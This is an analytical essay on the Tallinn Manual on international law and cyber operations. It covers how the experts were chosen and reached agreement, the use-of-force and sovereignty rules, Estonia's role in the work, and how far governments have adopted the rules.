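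Accounts differ on the number of experts in the first group. Schmitt (2013), in *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, names nineteen, including himself. *The Tallinn Manual and International Cyber Security Law* (2013) gives the number as twenty, possibly because it includes a member of the project's staff or someone who left before publication. Nineteen is the better figure because it matches the published list of names. The second group also had nineteen members, according to the CCDCOE, but some people, including Schmitt, served in both groups, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

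Larger figures usually include people who had no vote. Two observers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, one from NATO and one from US Cyber Command sat in on the first group's discussions. Thirteen outside specialists reviewed the first draft, and more than fifty reviewed parts of the second Manual.

### How the group agreed on a text

The first Manual took about three years and went through six steps:

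1. Each expert researched particular topics and proposed rules, with an outline of the explanation for each.
2. Three teams revised the combined draft.
3. The whole group debated the text at eight three-day meetings in Tallinn between 2010 and 2012, and sometimes sent it back to the teams.
4. An editorial committee met twelve times, in Tallinn or Berlin, to check the explanations.
5. Outside reviewers commented, and the committee revised the draft again.
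6. The group approved the final text in July 2012.

Specialists in each subject wrote the first drafts of the second Manual, and outside reviewers commented on them before the full group met. No single group of nineteen could have covered every subject from diplomatic law to satellites the way the first group had covered the law of war.

Every rule needed unanimous support, so members who wanted stricter or looser standards settled on wording that everyone could accept. Where the group found little state practice to rely on, it made the rules broad. In *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law of Cyber Operations* (Just Security, 2017), Schmitt quotes a rule that states have authority over cyber infrastructure on their own territory, subject to their international obligations, and concedes that it is "hardly a normative epiphany".

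The disagreements went into a commentary beneath each rule. As Schmitt (2014), in *The Law of Cyber Warfare*, acknowledges, the experts agreed on all 95 of the first Manual's rules but sometimes argued intensely over what they meant. They tried to record every reasonable view, including those of governments that no expert shared. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor who served in both groups, explains the wording they used in the second Manual (Jensen, in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). Schmitt's account is similar:

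| Wording in the commentary | Support among the experts |
|---|---|
| The experts were split | Roughly equal numbers on each side |
| A majority and a minority | A clear division |
| "Some of the Experts" | Several experts, or a small minority |
| "A few of the Experts" | One or two experts |
| The experts "acknowledged" a view | None, but they considered it reasonable |

One of these disagreements concerned Estonia's announced plans for "digital embassies", which keep copies of critical state data in other countries. Most of the experts thought that a foreign state would violate Estonia's sovereignty if it tampered with that data and disrupted the Estonian government's work, even though the servers were abroad. A few disagreed, arguing that sovereignty is exclusive by definition, so the same act could not violate the sovereignty of both Estonia and the country where the servers stood.

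Citing "the Tallinn Manual's position" is therefore often misleading, because the whole group supported the rules, but a sentence in the commentary may represent the view of only one or two people. Schmitt argues that this detail helps governments by showing them where they can expect little resistance and where they need to argue their case.

### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

The rule on the use of force shows how the experts applied old law to new technology. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another but does not define force. Under the rule (Rule 11 in the first Manual and Rule 69 in the second), a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as a use of force.

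The Tallinn Manual takes the phrase "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The Court used it to distinguish an armed attack from less serious uses of force. The manual applies the same test at a lower level, to distinguish a use of force from acts that don't amount to force. It also relies on the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the law on force applies whatever weapons a state uses.

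The test is simple at the extremes. An operation that kills or injures people, or damages or destroys objects, is a use of force. If a state opened a dam's floodgates by hacking its controls, for example, the effect would be much the same as if it had bombed the dam. An operation that causes only irritation or inconvenience is never a use of force. For cases in between, the experts listed eight factors that they thought would influence other governments' judgement:

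| Factor | States are more likely to call an operation a use of force if... |
|---|---|
| Severity | it seriously harms people, property or critical national interests |
| Immediacy | its effects appear quickly |
| Directness | few other causes come between the operation and the harm |
| Invasiveness | it penetrates secure systems in the target state |
| Measurability | the victim can specify the damage, such as the share of servers disabled |
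| Military character | it has a connection with military operations |
| State involvement | a state carried it out or was closely involved |
| Presumptive legality | it does not resemble acts that international law generally permits, such as propaganda or economic pressure |

Severity matters most, but the factors are considered together. A highly invasive operation that only makes a service temporarily unavailable is unlikely to qualify as a use of force, whereas some states might count a massive operation that crippled an economy. By this reasoning, the 2007 attacks on Estonia were probably not a use of force. The experts agreed that they were not an armed attack.

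This distinction affects how a victim state may respond. In the experts' view, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, which is graver than an ordinary use of force. Against anything less, it must rely on other measures, such as countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits in response to another state's breach. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, a view the commentary records but does not adopt.

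Tanodomdej's main objection to the use-of-force rule is that its eight factors have little basis in evidence. They come from a 1999 article by Schmitt, and neither the article nor the Manuals cite state practice or statements of legal belief to support them. Tanodomdej calls them Schmitt's intuition "disguised as an empirical method". "Disguised" is too harsh, since the first Manual credits the article in a footnote and its commentary warns that the factors are not formal legal criteria. But the experts promised to describe only existing law, and the factors are one scholar's forecast, however accurate, of what governments will consider.

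The invasiveness factor also hardly applies to DDoS attacks, like those Estonia suffered in 2007, because they overload a system without entering it. The experts could answer that their list of factors is not exhaustive and that a DDoS attack with severe enough effects could still qualify.

### The criticism that the group was too Western

Critics also objected to the choice of experts. Tanodomdej counts seven Americans among the first group's nineteen members and nobody from Russia, China, Iran or Israel, all of which reportedly conduct cyber operations. The remaining experts came from a few other Western countries. The German lawyer Dieter Fleck also complained of geographical bias in 2013, soon after the first Manual appeared.

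The group's evidence also came largely from Western states. The experts regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, which some of them had helped to write. Schmitt explains that lawyers generally find these four especially useful and that, unlike many others, they are public. The experts also used a US Navy handbook to help identify customary law. The United States has not joined the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, so when one of their rules also appeared in the handbook, the experts took this as a sign that the rule was customary. This was a reasonable way to test whether a state outside the treaty accepted its rules, but Russian or Chinese practice had no comparable role.

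The experts were describing rules for all states, but lawyers from a few allied countries may share assumptions that they do not notice. Unanimity among them is therefore less impressive than unanimity in a more varied group. One defence is that the experts spoke only for themselves, so the absence of some nationalities need not undermine their reasoning, but this does not rule out shared assumptions.

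Schmitt and the Centre widened the second group in response. According to Jensen, it included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus, as well as specialists in human rights, space law and telecommunications. Tanodomdej also mentions an Israeli member, but notes that most of the experts were still from Western countries.

The second group did not approve the rules carried over from the first Manual. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* explains that the original group approved the changes to them. The rules on force and armed conflict, including the "scale and effects" test, therefore still rest on the authority of the narrower group, despite the wider membership of the second.

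Eneken Tikk, an Estonian lawyer who coordinated the first Manual project, raised a different concern in a 2020 article for the Estonian magazine *Edasi*. Tikk calls the Manual valuable but argues that it focuses on what military operators may do and when a victim may respond. Tikk thinks most countries care more about cooperation, human rights and settling disputes peacefully. A more diverse group might still have had the same focus, because the Centre had asked for a book about warfare. The second edition covers more of these subjects, with five rules on human rights but only one on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

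For the third edition, the CCDCOE invited experts around the world to suggest changes through an online tool. The tool makes it easier to comment, but it doesn't give commenters a vote. Schmitt remained in charge as director and co-general editor, according to the University of Reading.

### The Hague Process

Governments had not been closely involved in the first Manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on drafts, in what became known as the Hague Process. Their legal advisers attended three two-day sessions in The Hague, under a rule that nobody would reveal who had said what. Some governments also sent unofficial written comments.

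About fifty states took part. Jensen puts the number at more than fifty, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, while Schmitt's figure of over fifty delegations includes some international organisations. Attendance varied between sessions. According to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*, more than 35 states came in April 2015, most of them neither Western nor members of NATO. Russia, China, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia all sent representatives.

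The experts did not have to accept any of the comments, but some comments changed experts' minds. In one case a US State Department representative spotted a basic error, and the experts rewrote a large part of a chapter. If they disagreed with a government but considered its reading of the law reasonable, they added that reading to the commentary without naming the state.

The sessions brought critical states into the discussion while many of them were still working out their own positions, so the experts had a chance to influence them. The states also influenced the experts, and the confidentiality rule makes influence in either direction hard to trace. The one correction Schmitt describes came from the most powerful government in the process. Attending did not commit a state to the result, and a state could send a lawyer just to find out what the experts were planning.

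### Estonia's share of the credit

NATO's part in the Manual was smaller than the Centre's name suggests. The alliance accredited the Centre and sent an observer to the first group, but it did not fund the Centre or approve the text. According to Schmitt, newspapers still described the first Manual as "NATO doctrine". The eleven countries that sponsored the Centre in 2013, including Germany, Spain and the United States, contributed more than NATO did.

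Schmitt had the most influence over the content. He chose the experts, directed both projects and edited both books, and his earlier article supplied the test for difficult cases on the use of force. American institutions also provided several of the other experts and much of the student research. The Dutch government mainly provided access to other governments. Rutger van Marissing, a Dutch official, told Lawfare that the Netherlands had sent the invitations through its diplomatic channels. The Centre or a group of professors would have struggled to persuade Russia and China to attend.

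Estonia proposed the Centre, hosted it and helped to pay for it. Liis Vihul, an Estonian, managed the first Manual and was managing editor of the second, and Schmitt credits her with much of its success. But only one of the first group's nineteen experts, the technical specialist Rain Ottis, was Estonian. Schmitt writes that nobody at the Centre tried to influence the experts' conclusions. If that is right, Estonia's government had little control over what the Manual said.

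Another institution might have produced a similar manual, since the US Naval War College had been working on the subject since 1999 and Harvard had just finished a manual on air warfare. But neither had done so by 2009. Estonia contributed a permanent home for the work, soon after an attack that clearly linked the subject to Tallinn.

Estonia has gained a good deal of prestige in return. Tikk suggests that the Manual may be the country's best-known foreign policy product. Estonia's president awarded Schmitt a state decoration, and the Belfer Center (2026) still describes the CCDCOE as the Manual's "institutional home".

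### Estonia's own diplomacy

Estonia had more control over its work at the United Nations. The UN set up six Groups of Governmental Experts on cyber security between 2004 and 2021, each with 15 to 25 member states. Estonia sat in every group except the first, starting in 2009. The groups could adopt a report only by consensus, so Estonia could formally block a text just as Russia or the United States could. Vihul's work for the Estonian delegation also gave it direct access to the expertise behind the Manual.

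The group that reported in 2013 agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. Governments had not previously agreed on this at the UN. Estonia helped negotiate the report alongside the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, but its presence in the group doesn't show that it changed any of their positions.

In 2019 President Kersti Kaljulaid set out Estonia's views on how international law applies to cyber operations. She went further than the Manual on one point, arguing that states could take countermeasures to help another state that had suffered an unlawful operation. The Manual's rule allows only the injured state to take them. A small country with powerful allies has a clear interest in allowing such help. The disagreement also shows that Estonia's government does not treat the Manual as official policy.

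Estonia then served on the UN Security Council in 2020 and 2021, and used its term to put cyber operations on the agenda. In March 2020 it joined Britain and the United States in raising the October 2019 cyberattacks on Georgia, which all three blamed on Russian military intelligence. That May, while holding the Council's rotating presidency, it organised an informal meeting on cyber stability. In June 2021, during Estonia's second presidency, Prime Minister Kaja Kallas chaired the Council's first formal open debate on cyber security.

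These meetings made it more normal for the Council to discuss cyber operations, but they led to no resolution, and Russia could have vetoed one. An elected member can choose the subject of a meeting during its presidency. Estonia used that opportunity well, but it gained no power over the outcome.

More recently, Estonia has helped other governments write their own legal positions. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* describes a practical handbook that the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries, the CCDCOE and the university worked on together and presented in Tallinn in 2025. The handbook could be especially useful to countries with few specialist lawyers, and countries that use it still choose their own positions.

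### Estonia as a norm entrepreneur

Two academic studies examine Estonia as a norm entrepreneur. *Small States and Big Ideas* (Crandall and Allan, 2015) considers whether NATO membership helped or hindered Estonia in this role, whereas earlier research had concentrated on small states outside military alliances. Its case study of Estonia's cyber security policy concludes that membership helped the country promote norms, though it also had limitations, and that promoting norms can be a powerful way for a small state to pursue its interests.

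The Manual's history is consistent with both parts of that conclusion. Estonia's place in NATO made it easier to find sponsors and American experts, but it also led people to mistake a book by independent lawyers for alliance policy. But a single case cannot show how Estonia would have fared outside NATO. Comparing Estonia with a neutral state equally active on cyber security would be a better test.

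*Let Them Roar* (Adamson and Homburger, 2019) compares Estonia with the Netherlands and concludes that both became norm entrepreneurs in cyberspace. Its case studies trace how and why this happened and how it shows in international debates about responsible state behaviour. The study covers norms that states make for other states, so it is more about diplomacy than expert manuals. Both countries were already prominent in these debates, and the study did not compare them with small states that had tried and failed, so it is better evidence of how small states become active than of how often they succeed.

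Neither study shows that Estonia changed how a powerful state conducts cyber operations. In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Discourse Analysis and Small State ‘Cyber Norms’*, Melby (2016) interprets Crandall and Allan as showing success at the stage when a norm emerges, before it spreads widely among states.

Melby also interviewed five Estonian officials and experts about their country's influence. They considered Estonia fairly effective in most of the areas they discussed, including protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the internet free and open, but said limited resources held it back. They reported good cooperation with companies on critical infrastructure but much less on internet freedom. Because the interviewees were closely involved in the policy, they are likely to know its practical limits, but they are not the best judges of its effect on other countries.

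## Did governments adopt the Tallinn Manual's rules?

No government has adopted the Tallinn Manual as a whole, and the introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0* presents the text only as its experts' opinion. Governments could still adopt individual rules by acting on them, repeating them in official statements or agreeing to them at the United Nations. Most of the evidence on whether they have done so comes from their public statements.

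### How states responded to cyberattacks

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf* (2018), Dan Efrony, formerly the Israeli military's chief lawyer, and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first Manual came out in 2013. For each one, they asked whether the states involved had invoked legal rights and duties like those in the Manual, and whether their reactions were compatible with its rules. They found only limited support for the rules. It was unclear whether states were ready to accept them, and governments differed in how much legal certainty they wanted. But Efrony and Shany thought that states might view the rules more favourably as they came to need coordinated responses to attacks.

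In one case, in November 2014, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, a film studio in California, and published employees' emails and unreleased films. They wanted Sony to cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. President Barack Obama called the attack "cybervandalism" and promised a proportionate response, while the secretary of state, John Kerry, accused North Korea of disregarding "international norms". Neither said which rule of international law North Korea had broken. In December North Korea's internet went down for several hours, and Washington did not say whether it was responsible. The United States imposed sanctions in January 2015.

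American officials could have made a legal case. Schmitt argued at the time that the United States could reasonably treat the attack as a violation of its sovereignty, which would have entitled it to take countermeasures.

The law was less clear when Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and released them during the 2016 presidential campaign. That December President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, imposed sanctions and accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior". He said the United States would take further action, some of it in secret. Under the Manual, intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful only if it is coercive, and lawyers disagree about whether publishing genuine emails to influence voters is coercive. The US government did not have to settle this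 question, because a state may expel foreign officials whether or not their government has broken the law, and the United States holds that the same is true of sanctions.

Efrony and Shany saw three strategies across their cases:

- Governments treated international law as optional. They invoked it when it suited them and otherwise talked about norms, crime or national security.
- They acted on parallel tracks. In public they condemned attacks and imposed penalties, and in secret they ran operations that they did not try to justify in law.
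- They graded their responses, deciding case by case how strongly to react.

A government that runs similar operations has good reason to behave like this. In late 2018 the *New York Times* reported that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. If Washington had declared two years earlier that all unauthorised operations against foreign networks were illegal, Russia could have quoted that declaration in response.

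Eleven incidents are a small sample, though, and the sample could include only incidents that became public. A government that says nothing about the law has not necessarily rejected a rule, and its lawyers may have consulted the Manual in private. The second edition, with its peacetime rules, was less than two years old when the article came out.

At least one prominent later case looks similar. In July 2022 hackers disrupted the Albanian government's online services and destroyed data. Albania blamed Iran and cut off diplomatic relations that September. Iran denied responsibility. The United States supported Albania and accused Iran of disregarding norms of responsible state behaviour in peacetime, which are voluntary norms that governments agreed on at the UN, not rules from the Manual. Albania, like the United States in 2016, chose a response that is lawful whether or not the other state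 has broken a rule.

Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, a 2019 reply to Efrony and Shany, objects to their asking whether states follow the Manual. The Manual's experts claimed only to restate law that already bound states. If that is true, a state that behaves as a rule requires is following older law, and the question makes little sense. There is also no reason to leave out operations from before 2013. Boer adds that the experts' claim is hard to refute because they described the law as it stood in June 2012 for the first Manual and June 2016 for the second. If states behave differently later, the experts can reply that the law has changed. Schmitt himself predicted that the United States would call a massively disruptive cyberattack an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury.

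Boer is right that Efrony and Shany took the experts' description of their own work for granted. But the Manual's influence is still worth studying, because a book can change what governments say and do whatever its legal status. Boer's point about dates also suggests a better test, which is to compare the eleven cases with earlier ones. Efrony and Shany did not do this, so their study could not have shown that the Manual influenced the victims, even if every victim had behaved exactly as the Manual says.

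### Is sovereignty a rule?

Some governments disputed the content of the rules, mainly Rule 4 of the second Manual, which forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Governments accept that states are sovereign but disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule or only the principle behind narrower rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention. The answer determines whether much state hacking is legal, since few operations amount to force and many involve no coercion. It also affects when victim states may take countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to an unlawful act.

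The experts described two ways to violate sovereignty. One is to cause harm on another state's territory. They generally agreed that physical damage is enough and that disabling equipment sometimes is, but disagreed about lesser effects, such as deleting data. The other is to interfere with work that only governments do, such as holding elections or collecting taxes.

In 2017 Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers with long experience in the US Department of Defense, argued that sovereignty was only a principle. Schmitt and Vihul published a reply defending it as a rule. The dispute spread to governments in May 2018, when the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, gave a speech at Chatham House in London. He said that some people had argued for a rule against violating territorial sovereignty in cyberspace, but that the British government's view was that "there is no such rule as a matter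 of current international law". Britain therefore saw the ban on coercive intervention as the main limit on cyber operations below the level of force.

Other governments then took positions of their own:

| Government | Can a cyber operation be unlawful just because it violates sovereignty? |
|---|---|
| Britain (2018) | No |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes. It endorses Rule 4 in general, but regards the exact limits as unsettled |
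| France (2019) | Yes. Any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may be a violation |
| United States (2020 and 2021) | Not as a general rule, though some operations below the level of force may be unlawful |
| Canada (2022) | Yes, if the effects are more than negligible. Spying alone is not a violation |
| African Union (2024) | Yes. Any unauthorised access by a state is unlawful |

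Most governments that have taken a clear side agree with the experts that sovereignty is a rule. Few, if any, have rejected it as plainly as Britain, which repeated its view in 2021 and 2022. But the rule's supporters disagree about what violates it. A state that broke into another country's foreign ministry network and copied files without damaging anything would violate the rule under the African Union's position but not under Canada's.

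This disagreement has practical consequences. Paul Ney, then the top lawyer at the US Department of Defense, said in 2020 that the department's view was similar in some ways to Britain's and that its lawyers had applied it when reviewing military cyber operations. So at least one state critical of the Manual was approving operations based on a reading of the law that the Manual's experts had rejected.

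Vihul has suggested why some governments have not tried harder to settle the matter. "Not all states want legal clarity. For some, ambiguity preserves flexibility," she told the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments on digital services. Her explanation fits the United States, which has extensive offensive cyber capability and would lose some freedom under a strict rule. It fits France less well, since France also has offensive cyber forces but adopted one of the strictest readings for attacks on its own systems.

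The dispute over Rule 4 is separate from the argument about who should control the internet. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) describes Russia and China as advocates of strict national control over digital infrastructure, which they call cyber sovereignty, while the United States and EU members favour an open global network. That argument is mostly about what a government may do at home, so a government could favour strict control over its own internet and still hold either view of Rule 4.

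### Deadlock and agreement at the United Nations

In 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the UN expert groups' conclusion that international law applies to cyberspace. The key question then became how the law applies, as a co-author of the 2025 handbook on national positions told the Council of Europe, and the UN repeatedly invited states to share their views.

The next expert group broke up without a report in June 2017, four months after the second Manual came out. Its members could not agree on whether to confirm that the laws of war and the rights to self-defence and countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba's representative objected that confirming this would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American representative, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act without limits.

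The Manual had detailed rules on all these subjects, but they did not help the group reach agreement. They may even have made Cuba's concern look more plausible.

In 2018 the General Assembly started two new sets of talks. Russia proposed a working group open to every member state, and the United States backed another small expert group. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021. The expert group got past one of the obstacles of 2017 by stating that the laws of war apply only in armed conflicts, and that citing their principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. Fifteen of its member governments, including Estonia's, submitted statements on how the law applies, and the UN published them together.

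The UN texts are less demanding than the Manual on some points. Under the Manual's Rule 6, a state has a legal duty to act when somebody uses its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm another state. The UN groups included a similar idea only in a list of voluntary norms, which says that states "should not" knowingly allow others to use their territory for such acts. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced such a specific duty existed for cyberspace, while other governments, including Estonia's, accept one. None of the UN reports of 2013, 2015 and 2021 cites the Manual.

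A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and ended with a consensus report that created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, describes the forum as open, inclusive and led by states. Diplomats from small states have chaired these talks. Jürg Lauber of Switzerland chaired the first open working group, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the second, and Egriselda López of El Salvador chairs the Global Mechanism. A chair can affect the wording of an agreement by preparing drafts and deciding which compromises to try, but cannot impose a text that a powerful state opposes, because the talks work by consensus.

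The new forum has so far given international law only modest attention. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, which summarises the forum's first substantive meeting in July 2026, delegates discussed international law on one of the five days, along with two other subjects. Neither of the forum's two thematic groups focuses mainly on international law. One, led by Australia and Egypt, deals with threats to critical infrastructure, and the other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, deals with helping states protect it.

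Experts also have no guaranteed access to the talks. Some governments objected to accrediting several outside organisations, while others complained that this shut out useful knowledge. The forum is creating its own pool of experts, but lawyers who want to influence the talks will often have to work through a friendly delegation, as Vihul did with Estonia's.

### National and regional positions

Outside the UN talks, governments could state their views without anyone else's consent. Khotcholava's UNIDIR article *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) reports that 37 states had published national positions by October 2026. That is about a fifth of UN members. Most of these states are in the global north, according to Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, published that month. Growth has slowed. Vindobona's *Austria's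 Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* (2024) put the number at more than 30 in June 2024, so at most six or so states have joined since then.

Many more governments have taken positions through regional organisations. The African Union adopted a common position in early 2024, and the EU and its members followed that November. Together the two organisations have 82 members. In the extract on CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law* page, the African Union's position reaffirms that international law applies in cyberspace and that states must not commit internationally wrongful acts there. The EU declaration also accepts that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty.

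Well over a third of the world's states have now endorsed some statement of how the law applies, but they mostly share just the general idea that existing law covers cyberspace, so these figures may not mean that the norm has reached a tipping point. The African Union and Canada, for example, disagree about whether spying breaks Rule 4, so it would be misleading to count them together as supporters of it. A regional text also shows what members were willing to accept as a group, and some of them may never have worked out a detailed view.

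The legal weight of these statements is uncertain too. Kubo Mačák, a law professor at the University of Exeter, spoke to representatives of almost 50 states about them. He argues that they are more than political declarations because they contain legal reasoning. They can therefore help lawyers interpret treaties and identify customary law. But governments seldom say what legal effect they intend, and Mačák wants them to be explicit. He also suggests that the International Law Commission could take up the question or the International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion.

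Estonia has tried to get more states to develop positions by helping to produce CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. Officials from 46 states discussed the subject at meetings in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. The African Union, the Organization of American States, Germany's foreign office and two academic institutions in Singapore and Tallinn supported the work. The project team launched the handbook at the UN in New York in July 2025, during the working group's last session.

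The cyber law handbook from the University of Exeter and CCDCOE covers why a government might want a position, how to organise the work, which legal questions to consider and how to present the result, and it includes a two-page checklist. HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook* reports that the handbook notes continuing disagreement among states about sovereignty and warns governments that others may treat their silence as acceptance.

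Estonia's influence here differs from the Manual's because Estonia is encouraging countries to publish a position, whatever that position is. A country that follows its advice may reject any rule in the Manual, including ones that Estonia supports. The meetings also reached governments in Africa, Asia and the Americas. Apart from North Americans, few of the first Manual's experts came from these regions.

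### What governments took from the Manual

Several national positions mention the Manual. The Czech Republic (2024) lists it with the Oxford Process and the Cyber Law Toolkit among the academic projects its position reflects. It also mentions the views of many states and of the International Committee of the Red Cross, so the Manual was one influence among several. The Dutch government's general endorsement of Rule 4 is stronger evidence, because the government names the rule and says how far it agrees with it. Germany's 2021 position cites the second Manual repeatedly.

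Some governments borrowed from the Manual without following it closely. Australia's 2017 statement on the use of force compares the "scale and effects" of a cyber operation with those of a traditional military one, in almost the same words as the Manual's rule. The wording suggests that Australia drew on the Manual, because the International Court of Justice had used the phrase only for armed attacks. Germany uses the same test and lists severity, immediacy and degree of intrusion among the factors, all of which resemble those in Schmitt's 1999 article. Germany added how well organised and coordinated the operation was, and left out several of Schmitt's other factors.

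In 2019, France explicitly rejected the Manual's definition of an attack. The definition matters because the law of war restricts "attacks" more tightly than other operations. The Manual's experts held that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of them also counted operations that leave a system needing physical repair. France counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily and even if nothing has to be replaced. Its definition therefore protects civilians from more kinds of operation than the Manual's does.

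The structure of the positions is weaker evidence. Many of them cover sovereignty, intervention, force, state responsibility and the laws of war, much as the Manual does, but so would any textbook on international law. Austria's 2024 position also covers diplomatic and consular law and neutrality, which the Manual discusses at length and the UN reports hardly mention. The Manual may have prompted Austria to include them, but Austria is a neutral country that hosts many diplomats, so it had its own reasons to cover both.

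These examples show that some officials consulted the Manual while writing their governments' positions. In France's case, the Manual influenced which question the government addressed, although the government gave a different answer. The examples come mainly from Western governments with many lawyers, and they do not show how common such borrowing is across all 37 positions.

### What would have happened without it?

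Governments would very probably have agreed that international law applies to cyber operations even without the Manual. In September 2012, before it was published, the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, set out the American view in a speech. He said that existing law applied and that a cyber operation causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably be a use of force. Schmitt later compared the speech with the Manual and found that they largely agreed. Some American officials may have seen drafts, but it is more likely that lawyers with similar training had applied the same treaties and court decisions to the same problem.

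The UN's invitations are another explanation for the national positions. Fifteen governments contributed to the 2021 collection because the expert group's mandate called for contributions from its members. Serious incidents also gave governments reasons to state their views. Governments published most of the positions after the second Manual, the UN's invitations and the destructive NotPetya attack of June 2017, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of these mattered most.

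There is some direct evidence that the Manual influenced governments. Brian Egan, who held Koh's old job, urged governments to publish their views in November 2016, a few months before the second edition came out, partly because the interpretations of non-governmental groups might not reflect those of most states. He also warned that silence could lead governments to misread one another during a crisis. Still, his first reason shows that the US government was treating expert texts as something it had to answer.

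In *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, the American law professor Rebecca Ingber uses the term "catalysts" for events that force a government to decide what it thinks the law is. She argues that they affect how officials reach a decision as well as when, and sometimes change the result. Ingber credits the Tallinn process with driving states to consider and develop the rules. The Hague meetings fit her definition of a catalyst well, because a legal adviser who had to comment on a draft needed instructions from their government. But the article was published in 2017, before most of the national positions existed, so it explains how the process could have influenced them without showing that it did.

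Without the Manual, governments would probably have written their positions more slowly and in more varied terms. Fewer would have used "scale and effects" as the test for force. The dispute over sovereignty would probably have arisen eventually, but Rule 4 gave both sides a definite text to argue about. The Manual had less effect on the interests behind the dispute. The United States and Britain already had reasons to want freedom for their own operations, and the experts could offer them nothing in return for giving it up.

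Another group might have filled the gap. The Red Cross was working on the laws of war in cyberspace, and the Oxford Process, a series of statements by international lawyers, began in 2020.

Tallinn Manual 3.0 will make influence even harder to trace. The CCDCOE began work on it in 2021 as a five-year project, so it would be finished around the end of 2026. Its experts are revising the rules in light of what states have said and done since 2017. Some of those statements, such as the Dutch and German positions, draw on the second Manual. If the third edition cites them as evidence of what the law is, the experts will partly be citing their own earlier work. The result might still be good law, because a government can adopt an expert's idea as its own view. But the editors should distinguish between governments that reached a view independently and those that took it from the previous edition.

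### How far did the rules get?

The Manual as a book clearly reached the first of the five levels of uptake. Governments discussed its drafts in The Hague, and lawyers still argue about it. It probably also reached the second, through Vihul's work for Estonia and the lawyers other governments had sent to the Hague meetings, but the evidence for this is circumstantial because the UN's consensus reports do not cite the Manual.

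Endorsement, the third level, is better judged rule by rule. Several governments have adopted the test for the use of force in similar words. Rule 4 has broad support in principle, but Britain rejects it and supporters disagree about what it covers. The legal duty to stop harmful operations from a state's own territory has won less endorsement, since UN negotiators made the equivalent norm voluntary.

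The fourth level requires official rules, and no treaty contains the Manual's rules on cyber operations. National positions come closest, but governments use them mostly to explain their view of the law to other governments, and not necessarily to instruct their own intelligence agencies.

There is little evidence that the rules reached the fifth level and changed how powerful states conduct cyber operations. Ney's account of American legal reviews suggests that the rules on sovereignty did not. Elsewhere, the evidence is missing. A military lawyer may have stopped an operation after reading the Manual, but the government would have had good reason to keep that secret.

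## Why did some other expert-written norms spread while others stayed marginal?

The Tallinn Manual's mixed record could have several causes, such as the secrecy of cyber operations, the choice of experts or the interests of powerful states. Comparing the manual with texts on other subjects helps to separate these causes. Since the late 1980s, small states and expert groups have worked on texts about naval warfare, private military companies, the internet, space and nuclear weapons, with very different results. Five questions help to explain the differences: who sponsored the text, whether it restated existing law, whether critical states took part, who had a practical use for it, and which level of uptake it reached.

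### Naval warfare

In 1982 Britain declared a zone around the Falkland Islands and warned that its forces might attack any ship or aircraft that entered without permission. Iran and Iraq attacked merchant ships in the Gulf during their 1980–1988 war. Most treaties on fighting at sea dated from 1907, and few countries had up-to-date naval manuals, so military lawyers had little modern guidance on such zones or on attacks against merchant ships. In 1988 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a private body in San Remo, Italy, decided to produce a manual.

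Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law*, recalls an open and rather improvised project. Dahl, a retired judge advocate general of the Norwegian armed forces, was one of 57 participants. Another 95 people were associated experts or observers, but only about a dozen formed a stable core. Each year from 1989 to 1994, specialists circulated papers, others summarised the comments on them, and the group then met to debate the rules. Louise Doswald-Beck of the Red Cross organised the work. Employers paid many participants' expenses. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association, whose members had an obvious interest in rules about attacks on merchant ships, helped pay for the 1991 meeting.

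The group finished the manual in June 1994. The manual mostly restated existing law, with what a later foreword calls "some progressive development". For example, the San Remo experts applied a proportionality test to blockades. The test resembles one in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage but does not clearly cover blockades.

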